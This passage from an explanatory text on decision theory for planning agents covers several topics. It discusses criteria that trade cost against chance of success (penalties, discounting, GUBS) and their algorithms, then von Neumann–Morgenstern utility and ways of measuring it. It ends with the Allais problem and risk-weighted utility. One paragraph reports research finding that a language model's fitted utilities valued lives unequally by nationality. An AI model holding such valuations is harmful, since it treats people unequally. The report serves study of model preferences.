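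Both versions select plan A whatever its cost, because A and B aren't tied in probability of success. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that under the dual criterion an agent may accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in the probability of success. The dual criterion is a lexicographic order that uses cost only to break ties in probability. Exact ties are rare in many problems, so cost may hardly ever affect the choice.

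### Putting a price on failure

Kolobov and colleagues also consider agents for which failure has a finite penalty. In their example, someone remembers only on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A private jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A regular flight is much cheaper, but they might miss their connection. Missing the concert costs no more than the price of the ticket, so they should take the regular flight.

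If failure carries a penalty of D, the expected costs of the two plans are

EC(A) = 100 + 0.01D

EC(B) = 10 + 0.05D

The plans tie when 90 = 0.04D, which gives D = 2,250. B is better if the penalty is lower, and A if it is higher.

The penalty has to apply to more than dead ends. Suppose the penalty, D, is 100, and the only action available in some state costs 10.1 and leads to a dead end 90 percent of the time. The expected cost from that state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, which makes it worse than a dead end even though the agent could still reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up at a cost of D wherever the expected cost of continuing is at least D. An agent choosing between A and B would give up immediately if D were below about 10.5.

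Freire and Delgado prove that, for any two policies with different chances of success, a large enough D makes the more reliable one better, but that no single D does this for every problem. For example, if plan A cost 1,000 instead of 100, the plans would tie at D = 24,750. This is a drawback for a designer who always wants to put the goal first, but it is correct for one who knows the cost of failure, because a precaution can cost more than the failures it prevents.

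Setting D too low can have odd results. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give an example with a safe route that always succeeds at a cost of 20. A risky route succeeds 40 percent of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10, the expected cost of the risky route is

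0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

An agent that minimizes expected cost therefore takes the risky route, even though that route fails more often and has a higher cost when it succeeds. Its average cost is lower only because its failed attempts have a low cost.

In this example the agent incurs the penalty only at a dead end. If it could also give up at the start, as Kolobov and colleagues allow, it would give up if the penalty were below 20 and take the safe route if it were above 20. It would never take the risky route. A penalty of 10 is a problem because it makes the goal worth less than the cost of reaching it safely.

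### Discounting later costs

Another way to keep the total finite is to give later costs less weight:

C_γ(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1

With a discount factor γ, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* (Koenig, Muise and Sanner, 2018) states that planners often discount costs purely for mathematical convenience.

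Discounting works like a penalty for failure whose size is hard to see. Suppose plan A takes 100 steps and plan B takes 10, each step costs 1, and an agent whose plan fails at the end keeps incurring that cost at every step forever. The agent chooses B if the discount factor γ is 0.9995 and A if it is 0.9996. Being stuck forever has a discounted cost of 2,000 with the lower value and 2,500 with the higher one, and the penalty at which the plans tied, 2,250, lies between them.

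Discounting also makes later disasters count for less. With γ at 0.99, entering a dead end after 100 steps is about 37 percent as bad as entering it now. The agent may therefore choose a route on which it is more likely to get stuck, if it would get stuck later than on the alternatives.

Discounting has also done worse in tests with agents that learn by trial and error. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) presents two learning algorithms for problems with dead ends, one of them based on a finite penalty. Both reached the goal reliably at a reasonable cost and did significantly better than standard discounted methods.

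### Adding a constant for success

Freire and Delgado's own criterion is GUBS, which stands for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. A run with total cost C has a utility of

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't

The agent maximizes the expected value E[u(C)] + K × P(π). The function u falls as cost rises but stays between a minimum u_min and a maximum u_max, whose difference we call R. For example, u(C) = e^(−0.01C) is 1 when the cost is zero and approaches 0 as the cost grows, so R is 1.

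If K is greater than R, every run that reaches the goal is better than every run that doesn't. A run that reaches the goal has a utility of at least u_min + K, which is greater than u_max, the highest utility a failed run can have.

This doesn't mean that the more reliable plan always wins. With u(C) = e^(−0.01C), the expected utilities are

EU(A) = 0.368 + 0.99K

EU(B) = 0.905 + 0.95K

The plans tie when K is about 13.4. If K is 2, every success is better than every failure, but the agent still chooses B because B saves so much and is only slightly less reliable.

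Freire and Delgado also work out how much reliability an agent could ever give up to save costs. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability p and another with a lower probability q. In the worst case for the more reliable plan, all its runs are extremely expensive, so its expected utility is at least

u_min + Kp

In the best case for the less reliable plan, its successes cost nothing. Its failures end in a dead end where costs mount up forever, so they get u_min. Its expected utility is then at most

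q × u_max + (1 − q) × u_min + Kq = u_min + q(K + R)

The less reliable plan can win only if q(K + R) is greater than Kp, which means

q/p > K/(K + R)

For example, suppose one plan succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds 89 percent of the time at a cost of 1. The ratio of their success probabilities is 0.89/0.90, or 89/90. If R is 1, K/(K + R) equals this ratio when K is 89, so any K above 89 rules out the less reliable plan, whatever the two plans cost.

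The derivation assumes that the agent keeps spending forever after a failure. If it can stop when it fails, as with plans A and B, a failed run can also involve little spending. The less reliable plan can then be preferred only if K(p − q) is less than R, and ruling it out in the last example requires a K of 100.

Crispino and colleagues compare criteria by the minimum ratio each guarantees between the chosen policy's probability of success and that of any other policy. The dual criterion guarantees a ratio of 1, while a fixed penalty or discount factor guarantees no ratio above 0. With GUBS, the designer can choose any guaranteed ratio in advance without knowing the details of the problem. The only other criterion Crispino and colleagues know of that allows this is α-MCMP, a modification of Trevizan and colleagues' rule. For the trip to the airport, a guaranteed ratio of 0.998 allows the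 traveler to leave immediately or in two hours, but not to stay at home.

GUBS has its own weakness, because a bounded utility function can't express how bad very high costs are. If K is 23 in our example, A's extra reliability is worth 0.04 × 23 = 0.92, which is more than B could gain by costing less. The agent would choose A even if A cost a million, just as under MAXPROB. With a finite penalty, the agent would always switch to B once A's cost was high enough.

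Ranking every success above every failure is also a strong requirement, because it implies that selling a house to pay for a private jet is better than missing the concert. A designer who disagrees can set K below R, but then gives up the property that motivated the criterion.

### The river experiment

Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a problem in which an agent has to cross a river just above a waterfall. It can walk upstream to a bridge and cross safely, or save time by swimming. The further upstream it enters the water, the less likely the current is to sweep it over the waterfall, which is a dead end.

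The river was a grid 5 squares wide and 100 long, with the bridge at one end and the waterfall at the other. The agent started on one bank, one square above the waterfall, and the goal was on the opposite bank. Every step cost 1. In the water, there was a probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 that the current would carry the agent one square downstream instead of where it was trying to go. The route over the bridge took 201 steps and always succeeded, so MAXPROB and the dual criterion would always select it.

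Freire and Delgado varied K from 0 to 30, the penalty D from 1 to 10,000, and the discount factor from 0.75 to almost 1. They used u(C) = e^(−0.1C) as the utility of cost. With K equal to 1, the theory guarantees a success probability of at least 0.5 here, and the agent succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every current strength.

In the two weaker currents, GUBS, penalties and discounting offered similar trade-offs between success and cost. In the strongest current, GUBS had a lower probability of success than the other two for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the attitude to risk in the utility function, and the results improved when they made utility fall more slowly with cost. The original function is nearly flat for long routes. A cost of 50 has a utility of only 0.007, so it is hardly better than a cost of 201.

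A well-chosen penalty led to routes at least as good as those from GUBS, which suggests that the main advantage of GUBS is its guarantee.

Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, made the problem harder by giving the agent a 1 percent chance of falling into the river at each step along the bank. No route was then completely safe. They compared GUBS, with K equal to 1, to a version of the dual criterion:

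| Length of river | Criterion | Chance of success | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Dual | 0.921 | 47.8 |
| 50 | GUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
| 100 | Dual | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 | GUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer river, GUBS took about a third fewer steps on average than the dual criterion, and its chance of success was only 0.2 percentage points lower. Leaving aside the steps in failed runs, the dual criterion took more than 10,000 extra steps for each additional success. Those extra steps could be reasonable if the agent drowns when it fails, but not if it only gets wet.

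Roche and colleagues criticize GUBS because raising K makes an agent more cautious, but the value of K doesn't show how often the agent will succeed. They instead let the designer set a minimum probability of success. A designer can also use the GUBS bound to find a K that is large enough. If the best achievable probability is p* and the designer requires at least t, it is enough to set

K = R × t/(p* − t)

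For example, guaranteeing a probability of 0.95 when the best achievable is 0.99 requires K = 23.75 if R is 1. In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) derive a formula for the same purpose. In their tests, the resulting policies had significantly lower costs than those from a method that puts safety first. Such a value may be larger than necessary, though. In the river example, guaranteeing 0.5 requires K = 1, which in practice gave a probability above 0.96.

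### What the trade-off costs in computation

A finite penalty is the easiest criterion to compute. Kolobov and colleagues needed only small changes to existing algorithms to handle it, but the dual criterion required new ones and was much harder to solve. They also show that a high enough penalty gives the same policy as the dual criterion, so a designer who wants to put the goal first can sometimes use the simpler method.

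GUBS is more demanding because the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already incurred, so the planner has to find an action for every combination of state and past cost. Koenig and colleagues explain that most non-linear utility functions have this effect. Exponential functions are the exception, but adding K to an exponential function makes the best action depend on past cost again.

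Freire and colleagues developed eGUBS-VI, the first algorithm to solve GUBS exactly, which works for exponential utility functions. They prove that once past cost reaches a certain threshold, it no longer affects the best action. From then on, the agent should maximize its chance of success and use the exponential utility of cost only to break ties. The algorithm works backward from this threshold to zero. The threshold was 44 steps on the shorter river and 123 on the longer one, so the planner had to store up to 123 actions for each square. Storing a new set of actions at only five well-chosen levels of past cost gave nearly the same expected utility.

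*Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca* (Crispino, 2023) introduced another exact algorithm, eGUBS-AO*, which uses estimates to focus on promising states. It can be faster than the simpler eGUBS-VI when the estimates are good or the problem is very large, but may be slower otherwise.

Both algorithms work out a complete policy before the agent acts. Crispino and colleagues' UCT-GUBS instead plans one action at a time, simulating 100 possible futures and choosing the action with the best average result. They tested it on a problem where a car may get a flat tire on any stretch of road and shorter routes have fewer spare tires. On the largest version, with 19,562 states, UCT-GUBS took less than 10 seconds per trip, while eGUBS-AO* took about 300 seconds to find its policy. UCT-GUBS also succeeded nearly as often as the best policy. But an agent can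 reuse a complete policy, so eGUBS-AO* could be faster overall for a car that makes the same trip every day.

UCT-GUBS did worse on small river problems with 25 to 75 states, where it was slower than the exact algorithms and its success rates were further from the best possible. Crispino and colleagues suggest that good estimates were harder to obtain because entering the water had more complicated consequences.

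Keeping track of past cost can still be practical for larger problems. Roche and colleagues' method also requires it, which expanded one of their river problems from 3,300 states to about 1.5 million. Their algorithm still solved each of 16 river and flat-tire problems in less than 5 seconds. The algorithm relies on costs being whole numbers with a fixed upper limit, and the number of states grows in proportion to that limit.

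### When to put the goal first

Kolobov and colleagues defend putting the chance of success before cost when no saving could justify a greater risk of failure. In their example, a group is planning to climb Mount Everest, and every route carries some risk of death. If the climbers consider their lives infinitely valuable, no finite penalty for death is high enough, so they should choose the route with the best chance of success and consider cost only if two routes are equally safe.

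This argument depends on every failure being fatal. A climber who turns back in a storm doesn't reach the summit but survives. If the only aim is to maximize the chance of reaching the summit, turning back is as bad as dying, so the climber should continue even when the odds are terrible. Someone who considered their life infinitely valuable would stay at home. A better approach would be to make survival the first priority and the summit the second, or to give turning back and dying different utilities.

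A more practical defense of putting probability first is that a designer may not have a reliable estimate of the penalty for failure. Roche and colleagues' risky route shows what can happen when the penalty is set too low, and putting probability first avoids that mistake. The designer may also not need an exact penalty if the more reliable plan costs only a little more. If plan A cost 12 instead of 100, it would be better than B for any penalty above 50, so a designer who was sure the penalty should be above 50 could choose A.

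A designer can also keep the goal but limit how much time, energy or another resource the agent may use. The taxi's goal could be to catch the flight without making the passenger wait more than two hours, so the taxi would have no reason to leave a day early. Koenig and colleagues give the similar example of a lunar rover that has to reach a target within its energy limit. An agent with such a goal can still maximize its chance of success, but it may have to keep track of how much it has used. A small change in the limit can also reverse its choice, from plan B if the limit is 99 to plan A if it is 100.

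## Measuring degrees of success

A plan can also partly succeed. Suppose a warehouse wants ten tons of tomatoes. One truck is certain to bring six tons. Another has a 75 percent chance of bringing all ten, and otherwise breaks down and brings none. The manager prefers ten tons to six and six to none, but as with the delivery robot's two routes, that ranking isn't enough to choose between a certain result and a gamble.

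The manager needs numbers that measure how good six tons is compared with ten, and a reason to average those numbers when the outcome is uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern provided both in 1944.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for an agent's preferences between lotteries. Below, L, M and N are any lotteries, including ones with a single certain outcome, and L ∼ M means L and M are equally good. The examples with fruit and chocolate follow *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022).

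1. Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. Someone choosing between an apple and a banana may like them equally, but can't have no view at all.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p for which M ∼ [p : L, 1 − p : N]. For the same person, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a certain banana.
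4. Independence: L ≽ M exactly when [p : L, 1 − p : N] ≽ [p : M, 1 − p : N], for any p above 0. Suppose one coin pays an apple on heads and another pays a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. If the coins have the same chance of heads, someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin.

*Preferences and Utility*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, defends the completeness axiom on the grounds that an agent has to act, and by acting it implicitly prefers one outcome to another. But a person who can't compare two apartments may still pick one, so a choice doesn't prove a preference.

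Transitivity looks safer, but *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's case against it. A machine gives someone electric shocks, and its dial runs from 0 to 1,000 and can only be turned up. Each step adds too little pain to notice and earns the person $10,000. At every setting it seems reasonable to prefer one more step, but setting 1,000 is agony, so it also seems reasonable to prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000.

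Anyone who would refuse even the smallest risk of disaster in exchange for an ordinary benefit violates continuity. The best-known objection is that many people make choices that violate independence.

### What the theorem establishes

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which

EU(L) ≥ EU(M) exactly when L ≽ M

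It adds that any other function with this property has the form au + b, with a greater than 0.

The main part of the proof is short. Take the best outcome, b, and the worst, w. By continuity, any outcome o is exactly as good as some gamble between the two, and the utility of o is the probability of b in that gamble:

o ∼ [u(o) : b, 1 − u(o) : w]

Now take a lottery over several outcomes. By independence, replacing each outcome with its equivalent gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Every branch then ends in b or w, and the total probability of b is

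p₁u(o₁) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

This is the lottery's expected utility. So every lottery is as good as a simple gamble between b and w, and the better of two such gambles is the one with the higher chance of b.

The argument assumes that only the final probabilities matter, not how many rounds of chance produce them. Poole and Mackworth call this assumption "no fun in gambling". Someone who enjoys suspense would count it as part of the outcome.

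Most decision theorists now use "utility" for preference, though classic utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham used it for pleasure or happiness. A parent who would die to save a child gives a higher utility to the outcome in which the child lives, regardless of how much the parent will enjoy it.

The zero and the unit of utility are also arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. If none, six and ten tons have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1, the manager could just as well use −10, 30 and 40. The ratio between differences is the same on every scale, so going from none to six tons always adds four times as much utility as going from six to ten. But the ratio between the utilities themselves depends on the scale, so a utility of 0.8 doesn't mean that six tons is "80 percent as good" as ten. Because each person's scale is arbitrary, the theorem provides no way to compare one person's utility of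 0.8 with another's.

It also doesn't show that the agent has an internal utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that an agent whose choices fit expected utility can also be described as having different beliefs and not maximizing expected utility.

### The standard gamble

The first step of the proof is also a practical way to measure utility, called the standard gamble. The manager gives ten tons a utility of 1 and no tomatoes a utility of 0. An analyst asks the manager what chance of ten tons, with no tomatoes otherwise, would be exactly as good as six tons for certain. If the manager answers 80 percent, six tons has a utility of 0.8.

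This is enough to choose a truck:

| Measure | Six tons for certain | 75% chance of ten tons | Better truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of delivering ten tons | 0 | 0.75 | Risky |
| Average tonnage | 6 | 7.5 | Risky |
| Expected utility | 0.8 | 0.75 | Reliable |

An agent with the goal "deliver ten tons" would send the risky truck, because six tons counts as a failure. An agent that maximized average tonnage would also send it, because that measure gives the tenth ton the same value as the first. Only the utilities reflect what the manager said about six tons.

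An 80 percent chance of ten tons averages eight tons, so this manager would give up two tons on average to avoid the risk. Economists call such a person risk averse. On a graph of utility against tonnage, a risk-averse person's curve gets flatter as it rises, a risk-neutral person's is a straight line, and a risk-seeking person's gets steeper.

In an example from Poole and Mackworth, an agent would rather have $300,000 than an even chance of $1 million or nothing, but would take the gamble over $275,000. If this agent has $1 million, it would pay $1,000 to remove a 0.03 percent chance of losing everything. An insurer could charge $600 to cover that risk and expect to pay out about $300, so both sides would be better off.

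The same person can be cautious about some amounts of money and reckless about others. In another of their examples, Chris has $29 and wants a $30 toy, but would also like a $20 one. Chris would happily risk $9 to win $1 on a coin toss, because losing still leaves enough for the $20 toy and winning pays for the better one. Extra money matters to Chris mainly when it makes one of the toys affordable, so the utility function looks much like a pair of goals.

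The right curve depends on what the outcomes are. Suppose the manager chooses a truck on each of 100 days. If each day's customers depend on that day's tomatoes, it makes sense to send the reliable truck every time. But if everything goes to a cannery where only the total matters, the risky truck is much better. It brings 750 tons on average, and if breakdowns are independent, it has more than a 99.9 percent chance of bringing at least the 600 tons that the reliable truck would bring.

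Long runs like this provide another argument for maximizing expected utility, because the average result over many independent repetitions is almost certainly close to the expected one. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that many important decisions, such as choosing a career, come up only once or a few times. Most of the debate is about the axioms because they don't rely on repetition.

### Partial and late success

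Haddawy and Hanks use questions about gambles to turn a deadline into a utility function. For a day of tomato deliveries, their model separates how much arrives from when it arrives:

U = k₀u(a₀) + k₁u(a₁) + … + k₁₆u(a₁₆)

Here aᵢ is the number of tons that arrive i hours after 8 a.m. Its utility, u(aᵢ), ranges from 0 when nothing arrives to 1 when ten tons arrive, the hourly maximum. The weight kᵢ measures how much a delivery at that hour matters.

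In their example, it makes no difference when tomatoes arrive between 8 a.m. and noon. After noon they steadily lose value, and after midnight they have none. The decision maker is also indifferent between receiving a constant amount every hour until noon and receiving the same amount every hour from 1 p.m. to midnight. This gives the weights

kᵢ = 1/10 for i = 0 to 4

kᵢ = (17 − i)/156 for i = 5 to 16

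The five weights up to noon add up to one-half, and so do the twelve later ones. If six tons in an hour has a utility of 0.8, single deliveries are worth the following:

| Arrival | Ten tons | Six tons |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. to noon | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 1 p.m. | 0.077 | 0.062 |
| 6 p.m. | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Midnight | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Six tons at noon is slightly better than ten tons an hour later. A goal could express this only if somebody had thought of that comparison in advance.

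The weights also let an agent choose between trucks when delivery times are uncertain. Suppose one truck is certain to bring ten tons at 1 p.m., and another will bring ten tons at noon if the road is clear and at 6 p.m. if it isn't. By these weights, the second truck is better if the chance of a clear road is above about 58 percent. An agent with the goal "ten tons by noon" would send the second truck even if that chance was 1 percent, and an agent with the goal "ten tons by 1 p.m." would send the first even if it was 99 percent.

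Adding up the hourly utilities rests on a strong assumption. Because u is curved here, five tons in each of two morning hours are worth more than ten tons in one. That is sensible if customers come for fresh tomatoes every hour, but not if only the day's total matters.

The sum also goes wrong if the warehouse has no use for more than 100 tons. If ten tons arrive every hour from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., a delivery at 7 p.m. is worthless, yet the formula still gives it some value. Haddawy and Hanks solve this by redefining the attribute to count only the tons that don't take the total above 100.

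For a single parcel, which can't arrive at every hour, they recommend asking about each arrival time directly. Suppose the delivery robot's owner assigns a utility of 1 to arrival by 15:00, 0.9 to 15:10, 0.5 to 15:35 and 0 to the next day. The classical planner could only report failure when the parcel turned up at 14:50. If a stalled robot means delivery the next day, these utilities make the ramp worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the corridors worth 0.5.

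Partial success doesn't have to involve quantities. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, a robot's goal is to put a block on top of a red block. Putting it on a block of another color has a utility of 0.7, and not putting it on any block has a utility of 0. The robot should then risk missing a red block only if its chance of success is above 70 percent. For goals that last all day, such as keeping a room at the right temperature, Haddawy and Hanks add up the utilities of each period, which depend on the temperature and how long it lasts.

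### Combining several goals

When an agent has several goals, the designer would like to measure the utility of each separately and then combine the results. Haddawy and Hanks do this by assuming utility independence. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among lotteries over its levels don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. This is stricter than preferential independence, which concerns only outcomes that are certain. For example, a manager may always want more tomatoes, but choose a guaranteed six tons over a gamble on ten when there is no lettuce to sell, and choose the gamble when there is plenty. Tomatoes are then preferentially independent of lettuce but not utility independent of it.

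If each of two goals is utility independent of the other, their joint utility has the multiplicative form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + kk₁k₂u₁u₂

The weights k₁ and k₂ are the utilities of fully meeting one goal and not the other at all. The constant k makes the utility of meeting both equal to 1, so k₁ + k₂ + kk₁k₂ = 1. With more goals, as long as k isn't zero, the formula becomes a product:

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

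Suppose a robot has to bring a projector and a screen to a meeting. Each is somewhat useful alone, but they are much more useful together, so the organizer gives each a weight of 0.4. Then 0.8 + 0.16k = 1, so k is 1.25 and having both adds 0.2 to the sum of the weights. Either coffee or tea would satisfy most people, so the organizer gives each a weight of 0.7. Then 1.4 + 0.49k = 1, so k is about −0.82 and having both subtracts 0.4 from the sum.

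The difference shows up when the organizer compares an even chance of both items or neither with the certainty of exactly one:

| Weight of each goal | Both or neither | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (complements) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (additive) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 (substitutes) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The utility of partial success can change which plan is best. Suppose each robot has an even chance of getting through a crowded lobby. If one robot carries both items, both arrive or neither does, so the expected utility is 0.5. If two robots carry one item each and their chances are independent, both items arrive a quarter of the time and exactly one arrives half of the time. The expected utility is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45 for the projector and screen, and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6 for the coffee and tea. So one robot should carry both the projector and screen, but the coffee and tea should be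 split between two.

With weights of 0.5, k is zero and the product term disappears. Haddawy and Hanks call this additive independence. It requires that preferences depend only on each goal's own chance of success, not on whether the goals tend to succeed together. A designer who ranks apartments by adding up scores therefore shouldn't assume the same sum will work for lotteries.

The multiplicative form doesn't suit conditions that have value only together, such as a truck being loaded and being fueled, so Haddawy and Hanks treat them as a single goal.

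They also warn against confusing utility independence with independence of events. If the only road to a depot is muddy, a truck may be unable to arrive both clean and on time. Cleanliness and punctuality can still be utility independent, because the mud affects what the truck can do without changing what its owner wants.

### When different questions give different utilities

In the standard gamble, an analyst fixes the certain outcome and asks for a probability. An analyst can also fix the probability and ask for the certain outcome, as Haddawy and Hanks do when they ask what delivery would be as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing. If people's preferences satisfy the axioms, both methods should give the same utilities.

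In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested this by asking people one kind of question and later turning their answer into the other kind. For example, someone might say that four tons for certain is as good as a 50 percent chance of ten. If later asked what chance of ten tons is as good as four for certain, the same person should say 50 percent. People's answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments, and asking for probabilities generally gave higher utilities than asking for certain amounts.

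Their explanation is that the second question changes what people compare the gamble with. A person thinking about four certain tons may treat them as already theirs. The gamble then means either gaining six tons or losing four, and people tend to be more cautious when they could lose something.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, found a similar pattern when they asked 65 economics students about health. In one session, students compared 13 years with moderate health problems to a gamble between 13 years in full health and death. The median student was indifferent when the chance of full health was 58 percent. In a later session, the researchers set the gamble at each student's own probability and asked how many years with the health problems would be as good as the gamble. A consistent student would have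 answered 13 years, but the median answer was 17.

The utility of a single health state differed by as much as 0.39 across five methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the utility of a single state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80. However, *Do Probability and Certainty Equivalent Techniques Lead to Inconsistent Results?*, another study of health preferences, found no difference between the two basic techniques on average.

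McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, suggested comparing gambles with other gambles, because people seem to treat certainty as special. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' version, the students said what chance of 13 years in full health would be as good as a 35 percent chance of 13 years with the health problems, with death as the alternative in both gambles. The median answer was 16 percent, which gives a utility of 0.16/0.35 ≈ 0.46 instead of 0.58. The two methods that compared gambles agreed when the researchers assumed that every year of life has the same value, but not when they let later years count for less.

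Which truck the tomato manager should send could depend on the method. If one way of asking gives six tons a utility of 0.8 and another gives 0.7, the 75 percent gamble is worse under the first and better under the second. If the risky truck had only a 60 percent chance of arriving, the disagreement wouldn't matter. So it makes sense to ask in more than one way and see whether the decision changes.

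Designers increasingly put such questions to a language model given a description of the user's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the answers are consistent. If a model estimates that a user would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, it should also estimate that the first could cost $100 more before the user became indifferent between them. In tests with flights, apartments and hotels, six models gave answers that no single utility function in dollars could reproduce. The largest disagreements were between estimates of what a user would pay for one option and estimates of the price difference that would make two options equally attractive. Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove these inconsistencies.

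### The Allais problem

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that challenges the independence axiom. One way to present them is with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
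| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Most also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost the same and D's prize is much larger. But no utility function allows both preferences. Setting u($0) at 0, preferring A to B requires

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million)

and preferring D to C requires the opposite.

Some expected-utility theorists answer that people who choose A and D are making a mistake. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. If one ignores them, the two choices are identical. People's first reactions to risky choices can be unreliable. Poole and Mackworth describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 72 percent chose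 to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described by how many would die, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

A second answer is that the table leaves out regret. Someone who draws ticket 1 in lottery B has given up a certain million and will regret it, so the outcome is really "$0 and regret", which is worse than the $0 in D. With this outcome added, the choices no longer violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility raises the difficulty that if theorists can always redescribe the outcomes until the axioms hold, the axioms rule nothing out. Adding regret is fair if the person really minds it, but this needs evidence other than the choice that regret is meant to explain.

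The philosopher Lara Buchak instead rejects the rule of averaging. Consider two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it just as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having none. In expected utility theory, both must get less value from the second cup than from the first, which is false of the person who would enjoy them equally.

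Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r that shows how much weight a person gives to doing well with a given probability. With utilities in order from the worst outcome to the best,

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where Pᵢ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as the i-th. A person starts with the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to improvements that might not happen.

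To apply this to the Allais choices, let r(p) be p² and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then

REU(A) = 1

REU(B) = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 ≈ 0.990

REU(C) = 0.11² × 1 ≈ 0.012

REU(D) = 0.10² × 2 = 0.020

So A is better than B, and D is better than C.

The theory also avoids a problem that the economist Matthew Rabin found with expected utility. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor they were. If they maximize expected utility, their utility for money must flatten out so quickly that they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, even a billion dollars. With r(p) = p², and if each extra dollar has the same utility, the person refuses the small bet but accepts the large one when the prize is above $3,000.

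Critics of Buchak's theory reply that it can lead people to turn down free information and to make later choices that conflict with their earlier plans. The theory also makes utilities harder to measure. A manager who values every ton equally but has r(p) = p² would say that six tons for certain is as good as a 77 percent chance of ten. The manager whose utilities flatten out gives a similar answer, 80 percent, so a single standard gamble can't show whether a person cares less about the last four tons or dislikes the risk.

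### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can also use the theory in reverse, starting with an agent's choices and looking for a utility function that fits them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models, which repeatedly chose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of the world. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, and the utilities of lotteries were closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes than in smaller models. The largest models also gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60 percent of open-ended questions. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. Later work casts doubt on how well such utilities predict what models will do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in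 *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of choices they had held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-utility outcome over work done for a low-utility one only 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance, whereas simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), however, utilities inferred from models' choices between actions with uncertain results described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

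## Scoring a whole course of action

An agent can't judge each of its actions separately if what it does first affects what it can do later. Suppose the delivery robot has two parcels, each worth 5 if delivered. On the fast route, the robot is certain to deliver the first parcel but drains its battery, which leaves only a 20 percent chance of delivering the second. On the slow route, it has an independent 90 percent chance of delivering each parcel.

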